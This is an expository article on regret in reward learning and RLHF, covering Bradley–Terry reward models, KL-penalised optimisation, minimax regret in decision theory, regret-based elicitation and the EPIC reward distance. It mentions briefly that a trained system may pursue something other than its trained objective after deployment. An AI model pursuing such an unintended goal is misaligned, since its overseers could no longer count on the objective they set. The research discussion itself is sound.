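# Regret as a Measure of Reward Learning and RLHF, and Its Alternatives

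## What regret measures in reward learning

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on an objective nobody has managed to write down. Engineers collect human judgements of the system's behaviour, use them to infer a function that scores behaviour, and then train the system to score well. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shaped much of how ChatGPT and its successors answer. Because the inferred function is an estimate, a system can score well on it and still do badly by the standard people had in mind. Regret measures this loss as the value of the best available behaviour minus the value of the behaviour that training produced, both judged by that standard.

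### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that already follows instructions. This model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each response in each situation. Researchers call it the reference policy because later training starts from it. In the standard recipe, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any response. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Companies now combine this with other kinds of training, such as practice on mathematics problems that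 a program can mark.

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two outcomes have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 2 gives the higher-reward outcome an 88% chance, and a difference of 8 gives it a 99.97% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). Here r̂ is the learned reward. The true reward, r*, is a function, assumed to exist, that scores outcomes as people actually value them.

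The practice stage does not simply maximise r̂. Everyone involved knows the reward model is a proxy, so the objective includes a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

maximise: average of r̂ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the responses that the new policy π gives, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The exact solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by exp(r̂/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The smaller β is, the further the policy moves from the reference policy toward responses with high r̂.

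### States, actions and the one-step case

Theorists usually work in a more general setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Lambert's example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the physics of the room supplies the transitions. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect:

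J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The usual model of a chatbot is a one-step version of this setting, called a contextual bandit. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends after that response. There are no later rewards to discount, so J(π) is the average reward of the policy's responses over prompts.

Treating each chatbot response as a one-step problem, or bandit, is convenient but not always harmless. In a real conversation the user's next message depends on the last response, and an agent that works on a task for hours takes many actions. Because a bandit is a one-step Markov decision process, theorems about Markov decision processes in general also cover the one-step chatbot, but theorems proved only for bandits may not hold for the agent.

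### The definition, with three responses

With value in hand, regret is a subtraction:

Regret(π) = J(π_c) − J(π)

Both values use the true reward r*. The policy π_c is the comparator, the policy against which the loss counts. Unless someone says otherwise, it is the best of all policies. Dividing by the range of achievable values gives normalised regret, which lies between 0 and 1:

Normalised regret(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

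Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, get the same effect by rescaling rewards at the outset so that the worst policy has value 0 and the best has value 1. (Not everyone divides by this range, and the choice turns out to matter when comparing reward functions.)

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 10, 8 and 0. A policy that always returns B has regret 2 and normalised regret 0.2. One that always returns C has regret 10 and normalised regret 1. A policy that returns A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time has value 8.2, so its regret is 1.8. A policy that returns A 82% of the time and C the other 18% also has regret 1.8, because regret is an average and does not distinguish a steady small loss from an occasional total one.

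Adding 5 to all three rewards changes none of these numbers. This is useful because comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot determine the constant. Multiplying all three rewards by ten raises B's regret from 2 to 20 but leaves its normalised regret at 0.2.

### Consequences rather than fit

Suppose a learned reward model correctly scores A at 10 and B at 8, but gives C an 11. Suppose also that the reference policy returns C once in a thousand tries and otherwise returns A and B equally often. The reward model then looks very accurate when tested on the reference policy's output, because it scores 999 of every thousand responses exactly right.

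Regret then depends on how strongly the policy optimises the reward model. With β = 1, the KL-penalised policy returns C about 0.5% of the time and its regret is 0.29. With β = 0.1, it returns C about 98% of the time and its regret is 9.8, even though the reward model and its fit to the data are the same. Conversely, a reward model that scores A at 30, B at 5 and C at −20 gets all three scores wrong, but a policy that fully optimises it returns A every time and has zero regret.

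Regret is meant to measure the consequences of optimising the learned reward, and fit to data is at best indirect evidence of those. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) rejects test-set accuracy as a sufficient check because accuracy is evidence about a reward model only on the distribution that supplied the test data, and optimisation moves the policy off that distribution.

The obvious alternative is to train a policy on the learned reward and then score it with the true one. Skalse and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, doesn't separate faults in the reward model from faults in the optimiser, and is no use for theory. It also requires access to the true reward, which is unavailable outside a laboratory.

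More broadly, Joar Skalse, the paper's first author, wants theorems because purely empirical methods, in Skalse's view, cannot give acceptable assurance about very powerful AI systems. Skalse thinks such assurance requires explicit, quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that others can audit. A bound on regret is one such guarantee. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, might eventually offer something similar, but Skalse doubts it is moving fast enough.

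This is appealing, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and "people's values form a single reward function" is harder to audit than the safety of a bridge. Skalse also acknowledges that the research agenda addresses only outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right objective. It does not help with inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on, which Skalse grants may be the bigger problem. A typical regret bound assumes a policy that does well by the learned reward, so it does not apply if the trained system does something else after deployment.

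### Worst case over what?

A guarantee has to cover cases nobody has looked at, so theorists bound the worst case. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over everything left open. The phrase means very little until someone says what is left open, and papers differ a good deal on this. (Minimax regret, the rule of choosing whatever makes worst-case regret smallest, is a further step that needs its own defence.)

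One can hold the true reward fixed and let the learned reward vary within a stated error. If every score is off by at most ε, full optimisation loses at most 2ε of true reward, because the learned reward can underrate the best response by ε and overrate a rival by ε. With true rewards of 10, 8 and 0 for responses A, B and C, errors below 1 cause no loss, errors slightly above 1 can put B on top, and errors slightly above 5 can put C on top. If the error limit applies only to the average over the reference policy's responses, C can come out on top under a much smaller limit, as the example with the score of 11 shows.

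One can instead let the true reward vary. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, fixes a learning procedure and a class of possible true rewards, then proves a limit on regret that holds for every reward in the class. The learner therefore has to cope with every possible true reward in the class, not just with every small error under a single true reward.

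The environment can vary as well. For EPIC, an earlier distance between reward functions, Skalse and colleagues prove a regret bound with a single constant that works for any transition probabilities and any starting distribution. Such a bound would be useful for someone who plans to reuse a reward function in an unseen environment. However, they argue that EPIC's bound scales regret in the wrong way for practical purposes.

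The main definition in *STARC* lets the pair of policies vary. Take any two policies π₁ and π₂ such that the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁. A distance d between reward functions is "sound" if, for some constant U,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(r*, r̂)

for every such pair and every pair of reward functions. Here the comparator need not be the best policy. It can be any starting point, and the bound limits the damage from any move that counts as an improvement under the learned reward.

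This standard is demanding. With C scored at 11, moving from "always A" to "always C" counts as an improvement, so the worst pair of policies loses the entire range, a normalised regret of 1. But the policy that training produces at β = 1 has a normalised regret of 0.03. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. Whether such a pessimistic measure is justified depends on how confident one is that the optimiser will stay within its intended limits.

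### Compared with whom?

The choice of comparator can matter just as much. Much of the recent theory of RLHF builds the KL penalty into the definition of value. For instance, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) defines a policy's value as its true reward minus the KL penalty, and compares the policy with the one that has the highest value. That comparator keeps some probability on worse responses to stay near the reference policy, so regret against it differs from regret against the best response.

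Kang compares this "KL-regularised regret" with what he calls temperature-zero regret, which does not depend on the trained policy. It is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest instead of the truly best response. Here is the earlier reward model, with C scored at 11 and β = 1, under each definition.

| What gets evaluated | Comparator | Regret |
|---|---|---|
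| True reward of the trained policy | The best response, A | 0.29 |
| True reward minus KL charge, for the trained policy | The best policy by that same measure | 0.05 |
| The top-ranked response, C | The best response, A | 10 |

So one reward model, learned from one set of data, has a regret of 0.05 or 10 depending on how it is used. The regret is a minor concern if the developer plans to release the trained policy, but a serious problem if they plan to use the reward model to pick the best of a very large batch of responses.

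Kang's own theorems, by contrast, show that under his assumptions the top-ranked response becomes correct long before the full policy converges. With n comparisons collected in advance, expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially in n, while the earlier guarantee for KL-regularised regret falls only as 1/n. Kang assumes that the class of reward functions contains the true one, and that every function in the class scores the best response above the runner-up by at least a fixed gap. He defends the gap by arguing that users cannot reliably notice arbitrarily small differences. The assumption still seems strong for language, where almost any good answer has an equally good paraphrase.

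### One policy or a whole run of them

So far regret has been a property of one policy, the one that comes out at the end. A large part of the literature means something else by the word. In online learning the system collects comparisons, updates, collects more and updates again, and cumulative regret adds up the loss over all T rounds:

Cumulative regret = Σ [J(π_c) − J(π_t)], for t = 1 to T

Cumulative regret and the quality of the final policy can rank learners in opposite orders. A learner that returns C for 50 rounds while it gathers information, then A for the next 50, has a cumulative regret of 500 but ends with a perfect policy. A learner that returns A for 99 rounds and then switches to C has a cumulative regret of only 10 but ends with the worst possible policy.

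Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state that a bound on cumulative regret gives no guarantee about the last policy. They therefore define the loss of the output policy separately and offer two variants of their algorithm. One balances learning against performing well along the way, and its cumulative regret grows roughly as the square root of T. The other only explores, and its guarantee is for the policy it returns. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) uses the standard bandit-theory term, simple regret, for loss measured only at the last step. Bad choices at earlier steps do not add to it.

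The choice between final and cumulative regret depends on who receives the bad responses. If paid raters read them and users see only the finished model, final regret is the relevant measure. If the system keeps learning from its users, cumulative regret, the sum over all rounds, is more relevant because every round is a real user's conversation.

The constants in cumulative bounds also matter. When the learner observes rewards directly, Wang and colleagues prove that cumulative regret grows only polylogarithmically, meaning as a power of log T. But for rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains the factor e^(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues say that their method's advantage over more exploratory ones holds when the KL penalty is strong.

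### Regret as a theory of human judgement

The word "regret" has one more use, which is easy to confuse with those above. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that regret describes what people are doing when they give feedback.

Their target is a standard assumption about comparisons of short clips of behaviour, called segments. On that assumption, people prefer whichever segment collects more reward while it lasts. Knox and colleagues imagine two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape costs something and the crash has not happened yet, so the doomed car has the higher total. Most people would prefer the other clip. On the regret model they are judging how far each segment departs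 from the best possible decisions:

regret(segment) = V*(start) − (reward collected + V*(end))

V* is the value of acting optimally from a given state onward. This version of regret assumes a deterministic environment, and the general version corrects for luck. The probability of preferring one segment over another is the logistic function σ applied to the other segment's regret minus the first segment's regret. The doomed car's segment has high regret because it ends in a terrible state.

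Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated this way suffice to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, and that the standard model can fail to do so. In their experiment, 50 people learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted their 1,812 usable preferences better than the standard model did, and the reward functions it yielded tended to produce better policies. Because the game was small and the experimenters had taught its rules, the results are decent evidence about that game but only suggestive about anything else.

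The two models make the same predictions for the one-step chatbot. Two complete responses to the same prompt share a starting point and nothing follows them, so the V* terms cancel and only the difference in reward remains. The hypothesis makes a difference only when people judge unfinished behaviour. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies it to that case. Its method, Regret-based Preference Optimization, treats preferences over partial chains of reasoning as judgements of regret and trains the policy on them without a separate reward model.

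On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method won 36.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length. Direct Preference Optimization, the standard method of that kind, won 23.9%, and KTO, a rival built on a different theory of how people weigh gains and losses, won 34.7%. KTO scored higher on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, with 30.4% against the method's 27.1%. The chat training data were synthetic and the mathematics data paired correct answers with incorrect ones, so the results are evidence for the training method but provide little evidence about how humans judge.

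Kim and colleagues note that their regret differs from cumulative regret in online learning. It also differs from regret as a measure of a policy's performance. The regret preference model is a hypothesis about how feedback is generated, and it could be entirely correct even if the policy trained using it had high regret, for instance because there were too few comparisons or too much optimisation.

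## Why minimise worst-case regret: arguments from decision theory

A developer who knew the true reward could calculate every policy's regret and release the policy with the least. In practice, developers have at best a set of candidate rewards that human feedback has not ruled out. Statisticians studied the general form of this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, and most of the arguments for and against minimising worst-case regret date from then.

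### Three rules for an unknown reward

Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, fit the feedback equally well, and the developer must release either policy X or policy Y.

| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Lowest value | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Under maximin value, the developer compares each option's lowest value and releases Y. This rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who stated it in terms of losses. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950) describes a zero-sum game in which the statistician chooses a procedure and nature chooses the state of the world. Wald thought it reasonable to guard against the worst state when nobody knew how probable the states were.

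Minimax regret chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The developer therefore releases X, which can fall short of the best available policy by at most 1, while Y can fall short by 9. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) called the quantity "loss" and avoided the word "regret" because he found it charged with emotion and thought it wrongly suggested that people always learn what they have missed.

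People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin value, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), but the two rules agree only in special cases. One is when the best achievable value is the same under every reward, because regret then equals a constant minus value. Wald considered such problems typical, and Savage thought minimax regret was Wald's idea until Wald disowned it.

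The remaining rule is to assign probabilities to the rewards and maximise expected value. If r₁ has probability p, X is worth 10p on average and Y is worth 1, so X is better whenever p exceeds 10%. Wald accepted this as the best solution for anyone who knows the probabilities, but thought that statisticians usually don't know them. Savage came to believe that people can and should use their own subjective probabilities.

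### With probabilities, regret adds nothing

Someone with probabilities over rewards might still wonder whether to minimise expected regret or maximise expected value. The two always give the same answer. Write pᵢ for the probability of reward rᵢ and Jᵢ(π) for the value of policy π under it. Then

Expected regret(π) = Σ pᵢ [max Jᵢ − Jᵢ(π)] = Σ pᵢ max Jᵢ − Σ pᵢ Jᵢ(π)

The first sum on the right is the average value a developer with perfect hindsight would get. It doesn't depend on π, so the policy that minimises expected regret also maximises expected value. At even odds, X has an expected value of 5 and an expected regret of 0.5, while Y has 1 and 4.5, so each pair adds up to 5.5.

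Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, give this short proof and point out where it stops working. If the chooser considers several probability distributions and guards against the worst of them, the hindsight term changes from one distribution to another and no longer drops out. Regret is therefore a separate criterion only when someone summarises it in a nonlinear way, usually by taking the maximum. (Tail-risk criteria, which average only the worst few percent of cases, lie between the average and the maximum.)

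Minimax regret corresponds to a set of probabilities over the rewards, even though nobody chose them. Wald and Savage both let the chooser randomise. A developer who follows X 90% of the time and Y 10% of the time has a regret of 0.9 under either reward, lower than the worst-case regret of X or Y alone. Someone who gave r₁ a probability of 10% would find X, Y and the mixture equally good. Wald called such probabilities a least favourable distribution.

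A developer who uses minimax regret and randomises therefore acts as though r₁ had a 10% chance of being true. That number comes entirely from the payoffs, not from evidence about the rewards. Lim and Park show that once data arrive, the rule that looked best in advance may prescribe an action that makes sense only to someone who believes the updated least favourable distribution. A reasonable researcher may not believe it.

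### The case against maximin

Savage thought minimax regret had serious problems, but he called maximin, the version based on worst value, "utterly untenable for statistics". His example is a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it loses 1 either way, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Under maximin the owner replaces the ladder, which seems defensible so far.

Suppose the owner could also run a free safety test that is wrong 5% of the time. If the ladder is defective, the plan "use it only if it passes" has an expected value of −1.45, which is worse than the −1 from throwing it away. A maximin owner therefore throws the ladder away whatever the test shows, and would do the same with any test that could pass a defective ladder. An owner using minimax regret follows the test, because the plan's largest regret is 0.45, compared with 2 for throwing the ladder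 away.

This matters for reward learning because human feedback serves as the test. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) offers a closer parallel, in which a planner knows how well off people are under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how many of them would prefer a new policy, but not how strongly. The new policy might ruin everyone who voted against it and barely help everyone else, so a maximin planner keeps the status quo even if 99% vote for change. A minimax-regret planner adopts the new policy if the share who prefer it exceeds average welfare under the status quo, so a 70% vote is enough when average welfare is 0.6.

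Maximin also depends on each reward function's additive constant, which comparisons don't determine. If we add 5 to both values under r₂, the lowest values become 5 for X and 1 for Y, so the maximin choice switches from Y to X, but the regrets don't change. A developer could fix the constant by convention, say by giving the reference policy a value of zero, but the maximin choice would then depend on that convention.

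*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes the same fault in energy planning. Suppose planners are deciding how many power stations to build, and one scenario includes a costly switch to hydrogen heating. The hydrogen bill is the same whatever they build, yet it can make that scenario the worst one and so determine the maximin choice. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost, which requires knowing that the scenarios are equally likely, would give 0.325. Minimax regret came surprisingly close to this for a rule that ignores probabilities, though the problems were very small.

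A more abstract argument rests on von Neumann–Morgenstern independence, the principle that mixing the same thing into every option should not change the choice. Suppose half the users get another system, H, which the developer doesn't control and which earns 0 under r₁ and 10 under r₂. The overall values are now (5, 5) if the other half get X and (0.5, 5.5) if they get Y. Maximin switches from Y to X, even though H is there whichever policy the developer picks. The regrets halve, so minimax regret still selects X. Stoye (2011) characterised the main rules of statistical decision theory by axioms, and found that independence is the axiom that selects minimax regret over maximin.

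These are good reasons to prefer minimising worst-case regret to maximising worst-case value. However, maximising expected value passes the same tests, so these reasons support minimax regret only for someone who cannot or will not state probabilities. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) takes a similar view for medicine, arguing that the Bayesian choice may be compelling given a credible prior distribution and that minimax regret works well for choosing treatments from trial data.

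### Savage's limited defence

Savage offered no general defence of his rule of minimising worst-case regret. In the early 1950s, he gave the example of an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same largest regret, so the rule recommends tossing a coin, though Savage expected readers to see at once which choice was sound.

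Worst-case rules can also give up a lot of performance in other cases for a small gain in the worst case. Savage's example is estimating a probability from a large sample, with squared error as the loss. The minimax estimate is 0.64% better than the observed proportion in the worst case, when the true probability is one half. When the true probability is 0.6, the observed proportion is 3.5% better, and its advantage grows as the probability moves further from one half.

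He did think the rule was acceptable when the minimax regret was small compared with what other serious options might lose. One can then tell a colleague who favours another option that the most one can lose is a small, known amount. He thought such cases were common because observation often costs little relative to the stakes. For example, Peter and Paul must place a joint bet on which side won a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Without evidence, they can get the larger of their two expected losses no lower than 0.5. If they agree to bet on whichever side leads in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, which requires neither to change his mind, that loss falls to about 0.0008.

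This is probably the best argument for minimax regret in reward learning, because it takes into account how large the worst-case regret is. If feedback has driven that regret close to zero, the developer hardly needs to care which decision rule is correct. The guarantee is weak while the regret is still large, and the choice of rule then matters a great deal. Savage grew more sceptical, and in his 1971 preface he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

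### An option nobody chooses

The main objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two options can depend on a third option that nobody wants, such as a policy Z that earns −10 under r₁ and 12 under r₂.

| Policy | Value under r₁ | Value under r₂ | Regret under r₁ | Regret under r₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Z | −10 | 12 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

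The developer rejects Z but switches from X to Y because Z is available. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice unless the new option is chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to Savage's rule in the 1950s. Savage retold it with the example of a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose.

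Randomising removes the problem in this example but not in general. With Z available, the best mixture is 62.5% X and 37.5% Z, so Z is now one of the chosen options. But if the policy added to X and Y is instead one that earns −50 under r₁ and 6 under r₂, the best mixture changes from 90% X and 10% Y to 40% X and 60% Y, even though the added policy gets no weight.

Comparing options in pairs can be even worse, because the preferences may form a cycle. Suppose three policies have values (0, 1, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0) under three rewards. If the policy with the smaller maximum regret wins each pairwise comparison, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking of options can represent such a rule. Representing it requires a function that takes the whole menu and returns a choice.

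Anderson and Zachary worry that in practice, when firms submit projects to a planner who uses minimax regret, a firm can gain by getting a hopeless project onto the list. Someone in an AI company who wanted Y released could likewise propose Z.

Savage accepted that adding an option can reverse the rule's choice between the existing ones, but replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He saw it as a rule of thumb for cases where "best" has no usable meaning. Anyone who ranks options consistently and follows the sure-thing principle (roughly, that states in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them) has, in effect, already adopted probabilities. Savage also thought the reversal looked natural in a group. A committee about to agree on chicken might well settle on duck after learning that goose is available.

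In the group version of Savage's rule, each "state" is one member's opinion, and the group minimises the largest loss that any member expects. Savage called this "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion held by one member counts as much as one held by a thousand. Similarly, a developer who treats each user's reward function as a candidate and guards against the worst case gives a reward function held by one user as much weight as one shared by a thousand.

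Later axiomatic work deliberately drops the condition. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the chooser has not reduced to probabilities. Stoye replaces the condition with weaker ones, which Anderson and Zachary explain in plain words. If no option's outcome depends on the scenario, adding a new option changes nothing unless it is chosen. The same holds for a new option that, in every scenario, does no better than some existing option. Neither of these conditions covers Z, because it does better than X and Y under r₂.

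This only partly answers Chernoff. It shows that minimax regret is a coherent way to choose, with stated principles behind it. It also explains why Z matters, since releasing X when r₂ is true forgoes 12 instead of 1 once Z is available. But the existence of Z is no evidence about whether r₁ or r₂ is true, and it doesn't change what X and Y would earn. Someone who cares about outcomes, and not about how they compare with what might have been, has no obvious reason to accept Stoye's weaker conditions.

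The other rules have faults too. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares such criteria by the axioms each satisfies, and the X and Y table already shows the trade-offs. Adding an option can reverse a choice made by minimax regret, and adding a constant to one reward can reverse a choice made by maximin. Giving every reward equal probability avoids both problems, but the choice then depends on how many times each reward is listed. X has the higher average if r₁ and r₂ are each listed once, but Y does if the list contains r₁ once and ten near-copies of r₂. This could easily happen with a batch of similar reward models, and only someone with real probabilities would know to split r₂'s share among the copies.

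In reward learning the menu is often the set of all policies, so no option can be added to it. The same problem can then arise from the choice of comparator. A developer who chooses between X and Y by minimising worst-case regret releases X if Z is too far from the reference policy to count, but releases Y if the comparator is the best of all policies.

### The unit of regret

Taking the largest regret across several rewards requires a common unit. If we measure r₂ in units a twentieth of the size, Y earns 20 under it, the largest regrets of X and Y become 20 and 9, and the choice changes from X to Y. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a unit of sorts, but that unit reflects how consistently people choose. If r₁ and r₂ come from two groups of raters, the more consistent group will tend to have larger reward differences and so influence the worst case more, whether or not it cares more.

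Normalising regret is the natural fix, but it changes the answer too. With only X and Y available, the range of values is 9 under r₁ and 1 under r₂. Dividing by these gives X a normalised regret of 0 under r₁ and 1 under r₂, and Y the reverse, so X no longer clearly wins but ties with Y. Any two policies tie in this way when they are the only ones available and the two rewards rank them in opposite orders. Once values under each reward are scaled to run from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, regret is one minus value, so minimax regret and maximin become the same rule.

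Normalised regret also violates one of the conditions that Stoye kept. Suppose we add a policy W that earns −90 under r₁ and 0 under r₂. W is worse than Y under both rewards, and under plain regret the developer still chooses X. But W widens the range under r₁ to 100, which reduces Y's largest normalised regret to 0.09 and makes Y the clear choice. When the range covers all policies, a candidate reward under which some behaviour would be catastrophic has a very large range, so ordinary losses under it produce little normalised regret.

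Dividing by the range is one way of weighting the candidate rewards. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) gives each state's regret its own weight, and shows that the choice generally differs from the unweighted one unless all the weights are equal. Weighting matters a great deal when taking the worst case over many candidate rewards, but not when there is a single known true reward, because dividing every policy's regret by the same number cannot change their order.

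### Choosing what to ask

Regret can also guide which questions to ask people. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state, and treat any reward function within the bounds as feasible. Their method finds the policy whose largest regret over all feasible rewards is smallest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever feasible reward is true. If δ is too large, the user is asked whether a particular reward is at least some value b, and the answer tightens a bound.

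Worst-case regret can also guide which question to ask about the reward. In a one-step problem, suppose action A is worth between 6 and 10, B between 5 and 9, and C between −50 and 4. C is the most uncertain, but it can never be the best action, so no answer about it helps. Choosing A risks a regret of at most 3, which occurs if A is worth 6 and B is worth 9. Asking whether A is worth at least 8 could cut that to 1. Regan and Boutilier's "current solution" strategy generalises this idea. For each action in each state, it takes the gap between the reward's upper and lower bounds and weights it by how often that action is taken there by the current policy, or by the rival policy that would give the current one the most regret. It then asks about the reward with the largest weighted gap.

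They tested the strategy on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards (10 states times 5 actions). On average, it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions, and a nearly optimal one in fewer than 50. At the end, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards, measured by the total width of the bounds, remained. Always asking about the reward with the widest bounds left only 16%, but reduced regret more slowly. This shows that learning the reward accurately is a different task from learning what to do.

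A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. The same questioning strategy, when based on maximin policies, covered 68%. In both tests, the regret-based method also achieved better worst-case value than the maximin method, except very early on, because its questions were more informative, even though maximin is meant to maximise worst-case value.

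These problems are very different from training a language model. Computing minimax regret exactly was practical only for small problems, and the server test used an approximation. The simulated users also answered every question correctly, whereas human raters make mistakes. A single wrong answer about a bound can exclude the true reward from the feasible set, and then δ no longer limits the true regret. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Researchers have since used minimax regret as a training objective for language models, but standard RLHF keeps only one fitted reward model, so it has no set of feasible rewards over which to take a worst case.

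## Measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one

Standard RLHF keeps one learned reward function, and theorists would like a measure of its distance from the true one that guarantees small regret when the distance is small. Measuring the size of the difference between the two functions doesn't work. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 10, 8 and 0. Multiplying all three by 100 gives a reward function about 1,268 away in Euclidean distance, yet it ranks all policies in the same order. Dividing the true rewards by 1,000 instead gives a function only 0.026 away from its own negative, yet those two rank policies in opposite orders, so the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

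### Changes that leave the ordering alone

A better distance would be zero whenever two reward functions rank all policies identically. Defining such a distance requires knowing which changes to a reward function preserve the ranking. One is multiplying every reward by a positive constant, such as 100.

Another is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. For a robot looking for its charger, Φ might be higher near the charger, so that the robot gains reward for approaching and loses reward for retreating. Over a whole run, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that shaping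 preserves the optimal policies in every environment. For the one-step chatbot, shaping adds the same constant to the reward for every response to a given prompt, which comparisons between those responses can't reveal.

The remaining change is redistribution of reward over next states. If an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, then a reward of 4 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 2 for either. Rewards for transitions that can never happen can take any value. Unlike scaling and shaping, redistribution depends on the environment, because different transition probabilities give different averages.

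In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### EPIC and DARD

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which they believed was the first way to evaluate a reward function quantitatively without training a policy on it. They wanted to know how well a reward function would work in other environments. Suppose a user prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first, Z second and Y last. A trained agent goes to X, so nobody notices the mistake until X becomes unreachable and the agent goes to Z instead of Y.

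EPIC first removes shaping by replacing each reward function R with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn from fixed distributions, whether or not the environment permits the resulting transitions. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term and raises the average that follows by the same amount, so the potential cancels. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised functions over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, about 0.71 for a correlation of 0, and 1 for a correlation of −1. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant leaves the correlation, and therefore the distance, unchanged.

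The coverage distribution matters a great deal. Take the learned reward that scores A and B correctly but gives C an 11. With a single prompt, only the correlation step does any work. If the three responses count equally, the distance is 0.90. If we weight them by how often the reference policy returns them, with C at one in a thousand, the distance falls to 0.17. (Test error on a fixed dataset depends on coverage in much the same way.)

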